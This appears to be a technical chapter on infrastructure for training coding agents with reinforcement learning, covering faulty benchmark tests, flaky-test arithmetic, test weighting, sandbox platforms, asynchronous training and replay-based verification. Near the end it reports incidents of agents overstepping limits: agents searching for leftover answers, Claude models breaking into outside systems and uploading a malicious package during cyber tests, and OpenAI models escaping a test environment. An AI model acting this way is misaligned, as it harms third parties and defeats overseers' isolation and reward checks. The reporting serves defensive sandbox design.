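SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI initially recommended as a replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, others let incomplete work pass, and some task descriptions are vague or misleading. The company Datacurve found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes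 a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, people write each DeepSWE verifier by hand to check observable behaviour.

These errors don't average out over many episodes, because the tests reject the same correct patch every time. Training on the pylint task would reinforce only the agents that guessed or remembered the name. OpenAI saw a hint of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the web framework Django had introduced a parameter that the task didn't mention. Keeping only tasks that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail wouldn't remove such a task, since a few lucky guesses would be enough to keep it in.

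Builders can check a test suite for both errors by running it on patches known to be correct or incorrect. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for model-generated suites, using a pool of each kind of patch for the same issue. The reviewed attempts in CodeMidas serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

### Flaky tests

Flaky tests, which fail at random, often depend on timing or the network. Most of the 56 tasks that Prime Intellect removed from R2E-Gym had such tests.

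Suppose a suite has a 1 percent chance of a false change in each run. With four probes, about the number SWE-MILE uses in a bug-repair episode, the chance of at least one false change is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent

if the errors are independent. Over a group of 16 episodes, it is 47 percent. A system that ran the suite after all 47 steps of an average episode would have a 38 percent chance in a single episode.

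In SWE-MILE, a false test result usually affects two step rewards. If one of 100 pass-to-pass tests fails at random after an edit, that edit loses 0.021, and the next edit gains 0.021 when the test passes again. The agent in the eight-step example earned about the same amount for reading a relevant file. If the flaky test is the task's only fail-to-pass test, the change is at least 0.2.

A false failure in the final test run does more damage. If all 16 episodes in a group solve the task but one fails its final run by chance, that episode gets a leave-one-out advantage of −1, even though its work is as good as the others'. With a 1 percent error rate, 15 percent of such groups will have at least one false failure.

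A rate of 1 percent is plausible for tasks that nobody has screened. Badertdinov and colleagues lost 2.9 percent of their tasks when they compared three runs, as would happen if every task had a 1 percent chance of a false change per run. In practice, some tasks are much flakier than others, and screening mainly removes the worst. It misses many of the rest. If a suite fails 1 percent of the time, the four runs with the reference solution in CodeMidas would have only a 3.9 percent chance of exposing it.

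Larger test suites are more likely to produce an error. If each test in a suite of 120 gives a wrong result once in about 12,000 runs, 1 percent of the suite's runs will contain an error. With 1,000 equally reliable tests, the rate is 8 percent. Repeating a run whenever a result changes would remove most of these errors, but not those with a lasting cause, such as an overloaded machine.

### Using final tests to measure progress

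A test suite that is perfectly accurate on finished work may still measure unfinished work badly, partly because it has too few fail-to-pass tests. Most SWE-bench tasks have only one, and SWE-rebench V2 doesn't require more.

More tests don't always help, because their results may all change together. The tests in the pylint file can't load until `get_annotation` exists. Suppose such a file has ten tests, nine of which check features that already worked. All ten fail at the start, so all count as fail-to-pass. An agent can make those nine pass by adding an empty function with the right name. SWE-MILE would credit 0.18 for the empty function and 0.02 for the repair.

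Partial credit can also reduce the effect of a fault in the tests. An agent that fixes only the bug described in the SymPy task gets no credit under a pass-or-fail reward, but SWE-MILE would still reward the correct edit if each of the three bugs has its own tests.

The remaining difficulty is that some tests are harder to pass than others. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on programming-competition problems, which often have dozens of tests. On 53 percent of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were easy, meaning that over 80 percent of the model's attempts passed them. If all tests count equally, an attempt can score above average by passing a few more easy tests without getting closer to solving the hard part.

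### Weighting the tests

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, VeRPO, reduces the influence of easy tests in two ways. Let ρ_j be the share of attempts on a problem that pass test j. The weight of the test is

w_j = exp(−α · ρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

where N_j estimates how many tests have a pass rate close to ρ_j. The numerator favours tests that few attempts pass, with α setting how strongly. The denominator divides the influence among tests of similar difficulty, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score of an attempt is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

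Take a problem with eight tests that 90 percent of attempts pass, one that half pass, and one that 10 percent pass. If α is 1 and N_j counts only tests with nearly the same pass rate, the total weight divides as follows:

| Rule | Eight easy tests (percent) | Medium test (percent) | Hard test (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Difficulty only | 68 | 13 | 19 |
| VeRPO | 21 | 32 | 47 |

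With equal weights, an attempt that passes six easy tests and the hard one scores 0.70, while an attempt that passes only the eight easy tests scores 0.80. With VeRPO's weights, the first scores 0.63 and the second 0.21.

VeRPO adds this score, minus the group's average, to the usual advantage for the final result. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with up to four attempts per problem and tested it on problems from the contest site Codeforces. VeRPO reached 40.4 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for ordinary GRPO. Rewarding only the unweighted share of tests passed reached 29.4 percent, even though it gave the model a training signal more often than GRPO did. Without the weighted score, the rest of VeRPO reached 34.7 percent, so the score accounts for about two-thirds of the 8.8-point gain. Averaged over six benchmarks, the gain over GRPO was 3.1 points.

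Each attempt in these experiments was a complete program, so the results don't show how well the weights would work on a half-edited repository. If a task has only one fail-to-pass test, there is little to weight. Almost every patch passes the pass-to-pass tests, so VeRPO would give each of those tests very little weight, and a regression might barely affect the reward before the final run. VeRPO also makes tests with similar pass rates share their weight, even if they check unrelated features. CodeLift, which was tested on repositories, merges tests only if they give the same result on every patch in the group.

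Both methods also give the most weight to the tests that attempts fail most often, and some of those tests are faulty. For example, a test might require a function to be named `get_annotation` when the task didn't specify a name. If only one of 16 agents happened to choose that name, the test would wrongly reject the other 15 and carry more weight than any test that most agents passed.

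## Running sandboxes at training scale

Every episode needs its own sandbox, and many training systems start a second one for the final tests. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that Amazon's coding-agent training runs used an average of about 26,000 sandboxes each. At that scale, slow starts and idle memory add to the cost of training, and a fault in a sandbox can look like a mistake by the agent.

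### What a sandbox must do

A sandbox has to isolate the agent's commands from the host machine and from other episodes, because nobody checks those commands before they run. It must also resemble a real computer closely enough that compilers, package managers and databases work without changes. Finally, it must keep its state between steps, so that a library the agent installs at step 3 and a server it starts at step 10 are still there at step 40.

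Training also requires a system that can handle bursts of sandbox requests, because many episodes start together. When two of Amazon's runs started at the same time, they sent 132 requests in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second for that group of runs. Sandboxes must also use few resources while waiting for the model's next action. These waits took up 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's lifetime in the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled. A waiting sandbox uses little processor time, but the agent's files and running programs still take up space.

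### Function calls, containers and virtual machines

These requirements conflict, since stronger isolation usually means slower starts and more memory. DSec, the platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents, therefore offers four kinds of sandbox:

| Kind | How it works | Advantages and costs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs one script in a container that is already running, then cleans up | Lowest overhead, but keeps no state and isolates least | Competition problems, short GPU programs |
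| Container | Has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system | Starts fast and packs densely, with moderate isolation | Repairing repositories |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel | Isolates strongly, but needs more memory and starts more slowly | Security tasks |
| Full virtual machine | Runs a complete operating system | Can do the most, at the highest overhead | Android, programs with graphics |

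Function calls suit models that write a complete program in one go. A coding agent can't use them for its main work, because its later steps depend on what it did earlier, so most repository tasks run in containers. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a program that crashes the kernel stops all of them. DSec limits the damage by running its containers inside larger virtual machines instead of directly on the server.

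InfiX AI, the lab behind *InfiX-V1* (2026), gives each task its own microVM. Amazon uses ordinary containers. A microVM on Amazon's cloud would need either a whole physical server or a virtual machine nested inside another. Yan and colleagues say their containers don't protect against a malicious workload on the same machine.

### The scale and workload of DSec

DeepSeek runs DSec in several large units. According to Huang and colleagues, one unit has nearly 160 servers, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. It starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and has had about 380,000 open at once. The average is 35 starts per second, but the unit starts more than 5,000 per second at peak times.

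With 380,000 sandboxes open, the hardware provides about 0.08 of a core and 0.66 gigabytes of memory per sandbox, while a sample request in the paper is for 4 cores and 4 gigabytes. DSec can accept requests for far more capacity than it has because about 90 percent of sandboxes use no more than 5 percent of their requested processor capacity on average. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers, or 800 microVMs, on a single server without instability.

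The median lifetime of a sandbox is 17.4 minutes for a container and 15.5 minutes for a microVM, but the longest-lived 1 percent last over three hours and hold their memory the whole time.

A burst also makes it harder to decide where each sandbox should run. Each DSec scheduler checks a few random servers and picks the least busy of those, because if several schedulers all picked the least busy server overall, they would overload it. A scheduler's information may be several seconds old, so the server rejects the request if it is too full. The schedulers don't have to coordinate, so DeepSeek can add more of them as demand grows.

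Amazon's service instead reserves everything a sandbox requests, typically 2 virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, rather than sharing it among sandboxes. One type of server with 96 virtual processors has room for only 21 such sandboxes before its memory runs out. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average use was 10.5 percent of the requested processor capacity and 1.9 percent of the requested memory. Packing sandboxes more tightly would save Amazon little, because at list prices they cost only 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs, and it could make results less reliable.

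### Building and delivering images

Each task needs its own repository and libraries. In one week, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 sets of task files. Together with the microVM images, these took up more than 130 terabytes, far more than one server can store. Keeping recent images on each server doesn't help much, because in a typical job only about three containers use the same image.

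DSec builds each sandbox's files from layers. The base image contains the operating system and languages such as Python. A workspace layer adds the repository and its dependencies, and toolkit layers add programs such as the harness. These layers are read-only. When the sandbox starts, DSec stacks them and adds a writable layer on top to record the agent's changes. Many sandboxes can therefore share the read-only layers without affecting each other.

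The layers also make updates manageable. If every image contained its own copy of the harness, updating it could require rebuilding 100,000 images. With layers, DeepSeek rebuilds one. Unpacking an archive of the task files in every new sandbox would also avoid the rebuilds, but it would repeat the same work thousands of times. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using a recorded sequence of tool calls to keep the agents' behaviour identical. The job took 79 minutes with archives and 45 with layers.

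Most programs read only a small part of their image. In samples for five programming languages, the share ranged from 4.2 percent for JavaScript to 13.3 percent for Go. DSec therefore starts a sandbox before its image has arrived and fetches data from a shared file system when a program first reads it. It keeps the index of files on the server because looking up file names takes many small reads, which the shared file system handles badly.

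Huang and colleagues tested loading container images on demand with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten servers. It took about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already on the servers. Downloading complete images before starting the containers took 1.71 times as long and wrote over 1,600 gigabytes to each server's disk, compared with about 700 for loading on demand.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain in startup time from loading images on demand. Over 100 task images, the median start fell from 2.66 to 1.57 seconds, and network traffic fell from 21.6 to 1.59 gigabytes. The first read of each file became slower, and there was no gain when the image was already on the machine. Preparing the image in advance saved much more time. A sandbox started in about a second from a finished image, but took 36 seconds when the system had to build its environment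 from instructions.

Amazon doesn't load images on demand because this would require extra software on every server. Creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. But each of Amazon's runs reused a set of only 24 to 88 images, so a local copy was much more likely to be useful than at DeepSeek.

### Sharing memory and processors

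MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. The server and every virtual machine on it may each keep a copy of the same file data, and a virtual machine doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. DSec lets the virtual machines read a single shared copy, which lowered peak memory use by 40.2 percent in a test. It also removes file data from memory when a virtual machine hasn't used it for a while, and returns the space to the server. On its own, this removal barely changed peak memory use but lowered average use by 21.2 percent. With the shared copy, peak processor use rose from 26.5 to 41.4 percent, so sharing is less attractive when processors are scarce.

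Crowded servers can also change an agent's results, because a correct program may exceed a test's time limit when a neighbouring sandbox is busy. DSec lets users mark a sandbox as sensitive to delay, which gives it priority over other sandboxes and prevents them from running on the same physical core at the same time. When Huang and colleagues filled half of a server with other work, a chess-playing agent's steps took 45.2 percent longer without these protections and 17.3 percent longer with them. Shared memory and lower processor speeds caused most of the remaining delay.

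### Pausing when training is interrupted

Shared GPU clusters often interrupt one training job to run another. In earlier versions of DeepSeek's system, the harness ran inside the training job, so an interruption stopped the harness but left the sandbox in place. To recover, the system went through a log of the agent's commands and reused their recorded results. Running the commands again could have changed the sandbox a second time, for example by adding the same line to a file twice.

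For DeepSeek-V4.1, the company moved the harness out of the training job and onto DSec. The complete state of an episode now survives an interruption, and the training job reconnects to it afterwards.

Thousands of idle sandboxes may still hold memory during an interruption, so the training system has DSec pause them. DSec freezes a container's processes and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and shuts the machine down. A paused sandbox resumes automatically when it receives its next command. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much memory pausing saves or how long resuming takes.

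InfiX AI's system also pauses slow episodes. It stops an unfinished episode between two actions, saves the state of the agent and the sandbox, and resumes the episode after the model's next update. The task's clock stops too, so the agent doesn't lose working time while the model trains.

### Startup and per-step costs

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the time that infrastructure adds to an episode into startup, steps and coordination. For an episode with S steps,

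infrastructure time = T_create + T_ready + (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_S) + T_orchestration

T_create is the time to create the sandbox, and T_ready is the further wait until it can accept its first command. T_1 to T_S are the times to execute each action and return its result. T_orchestration is the delay added by the coordinating software. The formula leaves out the time the model spends writing and the time to compute the reward.

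Startup matters most in short episodes, while small delays at every step add up in long ones. Suppose each step takes 100 milliseconds longer than necessary, and a training run has a million episodes of 150 steps:

0.1 seconds × 150 × 1,000,000 = 15,000,000 seconds = 4,167 worker-hours

A worker-hour is one sandbox running for one hour. An extra second at startup would add only 278 worker-hours, because startup happens once per episode.

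These totals are small relative to a training run. Spread across 10,000 parallel sandboxes, 4,167 worker-hours takes 25 minutes. At about 6.6 seconds per step, the speed of the training run that Cui and colleagues timed, the million episodes would take about 275,000 worker-hours, so the extra 100 milliseconds per step would add 1.5 percent.

Graviet and colleagues measured this overhead for a single container, a hosted sandbox, containers under Kubernetes (a system for managing containers on a cluster) and a cloud virtual machine. For a trivial command, the virtual machine took over a hundred times as long to start as the hosted sandbox. For a task that included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap shrank to about 1.9 times. The fastest option took 23.4 seconds for 150 actions and the slowest took 42.5, a difference of about 5,300 worker-hours over a million episodes.

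All five authors work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox had the fastest starts in their comparison. Their employer doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the ranking depends on the providers and settings they chose. They used fixed sequences of commands and avoided optimizations specific to one provider, such as loading images in advance. A company that runs its own cluster would probably use them.

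Yan and colleagues found that the delay per command can vary even among systems that use the same kind of container. A command that does nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds in their own service, Sandman, compared with 14.3 in agent-sandbox and 203.5 in OpenSandbox, both open-source systems. A difference of 100 milliseconds per step is therefore realistic, although the team had tuned its own system more than the others.

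### Doing without containers

A small research group may not have a container cluster. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces containers with two older Linux features. A mount namespace gives each episode its own view of the file system, and the `chroot` command makes a private directory look like the root of the disk. The system copies the repository into this directory, along with a Python virtual environment (a folder containing one project's libraries). These folders typically take up about 100 megabytes, while a container image can take several gigabytes.

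Storage for SWE-smith fell from 295 to 13.5 gigabytes, about 5 percent of the original. Storage for SWE-bench Verified fell from 605 to 89 gigabytes, 15 percent of the original. Unpacking many environments at once can overload the disk, so the system limits how many it unpacks in parallel.

Yuan and colleagues trained three small models on 1,600 tasks with each kind of sandbox, then tested all of the trained models in ordinary containers. In the table, the gain is the increase in the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after reinforcement learning.

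| Model | Sandbox | Setup (seconds) | Whole episode (seconds) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Docker container | 88.9 | 367 | 3.4 |
| 3B | MiniSandbox | 23.6 | 273 | 3.4 |
| 7B | Docker container | 90.5 | 355 | 4.6 |
| 7B | MiniSandbox | 23.8 | 253 | 4.8 |
| SWE-agent 7B | Docker container | 90.1 | 342 | 3.0 |
| SWE-agent 7B | MiniSandbox | 23.1 | 291 | 3.4 |

The models learned about equally well with either sandbox. The shorter setup made a visible difference because the agent had at most 300 seconds to work. Saving a minute would matter less in a longer episode. DSec and LEGO-RL also start containers much faster than the Docker setup in this comparison.

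MiniSandbox works only for projects that need little beyond Python libraries. Of the 50,000 tasks in SWE-smith, about 20,000 passed their tests after a standard installation, and the team trained only on tasks from this group. Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping containers for tasks with strict system requirements. MiniSandbox is a good choice for experiments on ordinary Python repositories, but its isolation is weaker than a microVM's because all episodes share one kernel, so it is a poor choice for agents that might attack their surroundings.

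### Slow episodes and asynchronous training

Some episodes take much longer than others. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three existing harnesses. For one of them, OpenHands, they recorded how much time each stage took in 3,699 episodes. The table leaves out two short stages.

| Stage | Mean (seconds) | Median (seconds) | Slowest 1 percent take over (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 21.6 | 7.7 | 275 |
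| Agent's work | 840.5 | 708.4 | 2,801 |
| Final tests | 35.9 | 4.1 | 929 |
| Whole episode | 920.4 | 770.0 | 3,189 |

LEGO-RL sets a separate time limit for each stage of an episode. The final tests usually finish in about four seconds, but one run in a hundred takes more than 15 minutes. With a single limit for the whole episode, a slow setup would leave the agent less time to work, and a test run that hangs could continue until the limit expired.

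In synchronous training, the system runs a batch of episodes and waits for all of them to finish before updating the model, so the slowest episode determines when the update can begin. Du and colleagues examined a large job that ran episodes in synchronized batches to select training tasks. The slowest 10 percent of episodes accounted for 24.5 percent of the running time. The job stalled at the end of a batch 31 times, for a median of 38.7 minutes and once for more than two hours.

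Asynchronous training starts a new episode whenever another one finishes, and updates the model once enough groups are complete. DeepSeek uses it for nearly all of its reinforcement learning. It counts finished episodes across all tasks and starts the next task when the count reaches the size of a new group. A slow episode still delays its own group, because computing the advantages requires all of the group's results, but the other groups can continue.

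In a 7.5-hour comparison by Du and colleagues, synchronous training completed three updates and asynchronous training completed seven. Part of the difference arose because the GPUs in the synchronous run processed training data more slowly. After correcting for this, the team estimated 1.9 hours per update for synchronous training and 1.0 for asynchronous. This is one pair of runs, but the size of the gain is plausible given how long the batches in the other job stalled.

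The disadvantage is that an episode may come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. Du and colleagues allow a lag of one version. The training objective partly corrects for this with the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. Computing ρ accurately requires the exact tokens the model wrote, but a harness may shorten the history or reformat a tool call before the next step. LEGO-RL therefore records the tokens as the model produces them, instead of reconstructing them from the harness's transcript.

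Asynchronous training doesn't make the agent faster. In Du and colleagues' runs, the trainer, which updates the model, still spent 40.8 percent of its time waiting for episodes with OpenHands and 66.1 percent with Claude Code. The agents' work took 91.3 percent of the average episode, so faster text generation or command execution would help more than faster sandbox setup.

### Does faster startup speed up training?

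At Amazon, Yan and colleagues ran three pairs of training runs that differed only in how they obtained sandboxes for the final tests. One run in each pair created a sandbox when it needed one, while the other kept a pool of sandboxes already running, a technique called prewarming. The pool reduced the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds.

The runs with the pool reached their 24th update 9.4 percent sooner. In two of the three pairs, however, most of the lead came from a first update that was about 400 seconds faster, much more than the pool could have saved. From the second update on, the average interval between updates was 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer, so the experiment didn't establish that prewarming speeds up training once it is under way. The pool also increased the total processor time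 reserved for sandboxes by a factor of 2.46.

Asynchronous training helps explain this result. While one episode waits for a sandbox, others continue, so the delay slows an update only if the update needs that episode. Yan and colleagues traced the episodes that held up 3,734 updates. Starting sandboxes for the agents accounted for at most 0.9 percent of training time. Starting them for the final tests accounted for 4.5 to 6.8 percent without a pool and 1 to 2 percent with one. A pool could therefore still speed up training by a few percent, a gain that three pairs of runs could easily miss. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

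Starting large numbers of sandboxes reliably is a more pressing problem. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 working sandboxes with its default settings. With automatic retries and a limit on the request rate, it delivered all 10,000. Sandman, which has both features built in, delivered them in 308 seconds, compared with 547 seconds for the best version of agent-sandbox.

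A training job can also leave unused sandboxes behind. If it gives up on a slow request for a sandbox and sends another, the cluster may still complete the first. In one stress test of an earlier version of Sandman, the cluster had at least 4,181 more sandboxes than agents. Sandman now tracks each abandoned request until it has reused or deleted the sandbox.

### Faults that aren't the agent's

If a sandbox fails to start or loses its connection, the result is not evidence about the agent's work. Recording it as a failure would penalize every action in the episode and raise the advantages of the other episodes in the group. Du and colleagues therefore leave episodes that end in an infrastructure fault out of both the group's average and the model update. Episodes in which the agent reaches its step or token limit keep their test results.

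The exclusions covered 2.4 percent of episodes with OpenHands, 6.4 percent with OpenCode and 7.1 percent with Claude Code. If faults occur at random, 44 percent of eight-episode groups would contain at least one at the 7.1 percent rate, and 18 percent would at the 2.4 percent rate. An outage would instead concentrate the faults in a few groups and could make every episode in them unusable.

A system fault can easily look like a decline in the model's performance. In one run by Du and colleagues, the score on a set of test problems fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 episodes had reached the final tests. The other 112 had failed while the system was preparing the task.

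The cause of a failure isn't always clear. Most of the episodes excluded with Claude Code had timed out. A slow server can cause a timeout, but so can an agent that starts a program that never ends. If the system excludes every timeout, training never discourages agents from wasting time in this way. Under DeepSeek's rule, a crash counts as a failure if the agent caused it. This avoids the problem but requires finding the cause.

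Sandbox faults also affect step rewards. Suppose a system like SWE-MILE runs the hidden tests after the agent's first edit, and the sandbox for the tests breaks down. If the system records every test as failing, the edit receives a penalty of 0.12, the largest SWE-MILE can give for a first edit. The system needs a separate "no verdict" result so that it can rerun the tests.

A sandbox can work properly and still give the wrong verdict. Yan and colleagues ran the human-written fixes for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different conditions. Fifteen fixes passed under some conditions and failed under others, and 11 of those failed when the sandbox had no internet access. Sandman therefore checks settings such as network access, memory and the time zone from inside the sandbox before grading. It retries recognized infrastructure failures and, if there is still no verdict, runs a new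 episode. Before training, it checks that each task's human-written fix passes and that an empty patch fails.

### When isolation fails

An agent can accidentally damage the system it runs on. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file on its machine for some text. The search reached a special kernel file, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Another agent ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output.

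Because agents also search for leftover answers, DSec restricts what they can reach. AppArmor, a Linux security feature, blocks access to the platform's logs and internal communication channels, even for programs with administrator rights. The training system specifies which sites a task may use, and DSec blocks all others. For example, a task might have access to the public repository of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. These controls don't prevent crashes like the one above.

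Restrictions can also fail without anyone noticing. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access. All six could reach the internet, because the software that created them had not enforced the label. In another check, an unrelated container could run commands inside other sandboxes. If that happened to a sandbox running the final tests, it could change the reward. Sandman now requires a password-like token for each sandbox and rejects the no-internet label unless it can enforce it.

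A failure of sandbox isolation can also affect systems outside the training system. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also faults the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that they had reached the real internet.

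These were evaluations, but training runs depend on the same kind of isolation. Even a correct configuration may not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A check from inside the sandbox, like Sandman's, can detect a connection that someone left open by mistake but not one that an agent will open later, so the system also has to monitor network traffic while the agent works.

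## Verifying in the middle of an episode

An outcome reward needs only one test run, after the agent has submitted, so it hardly matters if that run is slow or leaves files behind. A reward for each edit needs test runs while the agent is still working. These runs must not delay the agent, change its files or let it see the hidden tests. Test suites often write caches, temporary files and database records, and the hidden test files have to be on a disk while they run.

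### Where to run the tests

The simplest method is to pause the agent, copy the hidden tests into its sandbox, run them and clean up. At the average speeds that Cui and colleagues report for bug repair, a test run takes 7.31 seconds and an episode needs about four. Pausing would add about 29 seconds to an episode of just over six minutes, or less if the tests run while the model is writing its next action. Cleaning up is harder, because deleting the test files doesn't undo what the tests wrote elsewhere. A program that the agent left running could also read the hidden tests before they are deleted.

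A more reliable way to clean up is to save the whole sandbox before the tests and restore it afterwards. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this when a search program tests candidate repairs. The method is practical only if saving and restoring are very fast.

The system can also copy the agent's current state and test the copy while the agent continues in the original. If the copy is complete, the tests have access to everything the agent has installed or changed. Copying is slow with ordinary containers. Dong and colleagues give ranges of 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds for saving a Docker container and 1 to 10 seconds for restarting from the saved version.

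Replaying the agent's edits avoids the need to copy its sandbox. The system starts two identical sandboxes and repeats in the second every command that changed the repository in the first. The tests run on the second sandbox's files, so the agent can't see them. However, the second sandbox matches the first only if each command has the same effect both times.

### The second sandbox in SWE-MILE

SWE-MILE uses replay to get the test results behind its step rewards:

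1. Before and after each action, the harness computes a hash of the repository, a short code that changes if any file does. This detects edits by any tool, including shell commands.
2. If the hash has changed, the harness adds the action to a queue, along with the repository state it should produce.
3. The second sandbox replays the queued actions in their original order.
4. After each replayed action, it runs the tests and records every result.
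5. When the episode ends, the system waits for any remaining test runs and then calculates the rewards.

In the eight-step example, only steps 5 and 7 change the repository, so the system runs two probes. The agent reads B while the second sandbox tests the half-finished repair.

Cui and colleagues timed 9,600 episodes, which needed 38,330 probes. On average, replaying the edit took 1.79 seconds and running the tests took 7.31 seconds, so a probe lasted longer than an ordinary step. But edits were about 12 steps apart, which gave the second sandbox roughly 79 seconds to run each probe. The episode usually had to wait only for a probe that began near its end, and the average wait was 2.07 seconds.

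Detecting edits also takes time. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 79.1 milliseconds to hash a workspace of several gigabytes. Hashing at every step would add nearly four seconds to a 47-step episode.

### What the short wait hides

The wait is short because the probes run in parallel, but they still use computing time:

38,330 × (1.79 + 7.31) seconds = 97 hours of probing

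9,600 × 8.90 seconds = 24 hours of final tests

Probing therefore takes about four times as much sandbox time as the final tests, though this is still modest compared with the roughly 1,000 hours the agents spent working. The second sandbox is busy only about a tenth of the time, but it also stays open for the whole episode, so the system needs twice as many sandboxes.

Cui and colleagues run both sandboxes on the training machines, where CPUs and memory are often idle while the GPUs work. They use the container-free sandboxes of Yuan and colleagues. A team that rents its sandboxes by the hour would pay extra for the second one.

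Whether the probes can keep up depends on

load = (probes per episode × seconds per probe) / (test sandboxes × seconds per episode)

For bug repair, the load is about 0.1. If it exceeds 1, the queue grows faster than the sandboxes can clear it.

This happened when Cui and colleagues trained agents to write whole packages. An episode had about 27 test runs, averaging 309 seconds each, while the agent worked for 1,762 seconds. Even with four test sandboxes per episode, the load was about 1.16. The tests took about 6,400 hours in total, compared with 1,400 for the agents' work. Grouping consecutive edits to the same files saved only about three test runs per episode.

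In 65 percent of these episodes, some probes were unfinished when the agent stopped. The system let them continue while other episodes in the batch were running, and by the end of the batch the probes were complete for 96 percent of episodes. This avoids much of the waiting but doesn't reduce the computation. Testing less often, as CodeLift does, may work better for slow test suites.

### When replay goes wrong

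A replayed command may have a different effect if it downloads a newer version of a package, generates a random value, or depends on a server running only in the agent's sandbox. If the harness hashes only the repository, it also won't queue for replay a command that installs software elsewhere, and the tests may then fail because a library is missing. A correct edit would receive a penalty for a fault in the replay.

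Cui and colleagues argue that replay suits software tasks because the agent mostly changes files in a controlled sandbox. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested replay on 94 SWE-bench episodes. They repeated every recorded command in a new container and compared the output and changed files after each step, ignoring expected differences such as timestamps and memory addresses. Only 70 episodes (74 percent) matched throughout. The others printed values that changed from run to run.

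This check is stricter than necessary for a probe, since a different printed value doesn't matter if the files are the same. SWE-MILE's replays therefore probably fail less than 26 percent of the time. But Shen and colleagues ran their containers without network access, which removed one of the main causes of divergence.

Replay can be less reliable for other kinds of agents. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, repeating the recorded actions failed to reproduce 15 of 80 states. One cause was that earlier tasks had changed the order of recently used apps.

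The system should at least check the state restored by a replay before using it. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a training system that accepts a replay only if the restored state matches a recorded fingerprint, and otherwise sets the episode aside. For a step reward, a mismatch should count as "no verdict", like a broken sandbox.

### Snapshots and forks

Estimating a step's value from repeated continuations requires test results and a way for the model to resume work from the same point several times. A snapshot is a saved state of the sandbox, and a fork is a new sandbox that starts from a snapshot.

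Snapshots and replay can also work together. Shen and colleagues took a snapshot of each container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To continue from any other step, they restored the nearest earlier snapshot and replayed the commands in between. They ran 15,576 continuations this way from 47 failed episodes.

Forks also make comparisons more precise, because attempts from the same snapshot share the same past. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, prove this for leave-one-out advantages among K attempts. The variance of such an advantage is

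independent episodes: K/(K − 1) × (variance after the fork + variance of V at the fork)

forks from one state: K/(K − 1) × variance after the fork

where V is the chance of success. Forking removes the luck that came before the chosen step, but not the luck that follows.

The proof assumes that a restored sandbox behaves exactly like the original. If it doesn't, the error can be systematic. Suppose the agent started a database server at step 10, and a snapshot at step 20 omits it. The original attempt continues with the server, while the alternatives run without it. If an action succeeds 60 percent of the time with the server and 40 percent without it, the original action will look 20 percentage points better than an identical alternative.

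Li and colleagues and He and colleagues both compare the original attempt with restored ones. An incomplete snapshot would therefore bias training toward whatever the model did the first time. Comparing only restored attempts with one another would avoid this bias, but they would all still be missing the server.

### What a snapshot must contain

A list of code changes is often not enough to restore an agent's progress. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) tested this with a task in which part of the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the repository. New agents then had 200,000 tokens to finish the work. Of the five agents in each condition, none succeeded from the original state, none succeeded with only the code changes, and four succeeded with a full snapshot.

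They designed this task to need the database, and Graviet works for the sandbox company Daytona. On another task, where the progress was in ordinary files, restoring the code changes or repeating the commands was enough in all four trials. The database was also a file, so copying the whole disk would have preserved it. The experiment is good evidence for saving more than the repository, but not for saving running programs.

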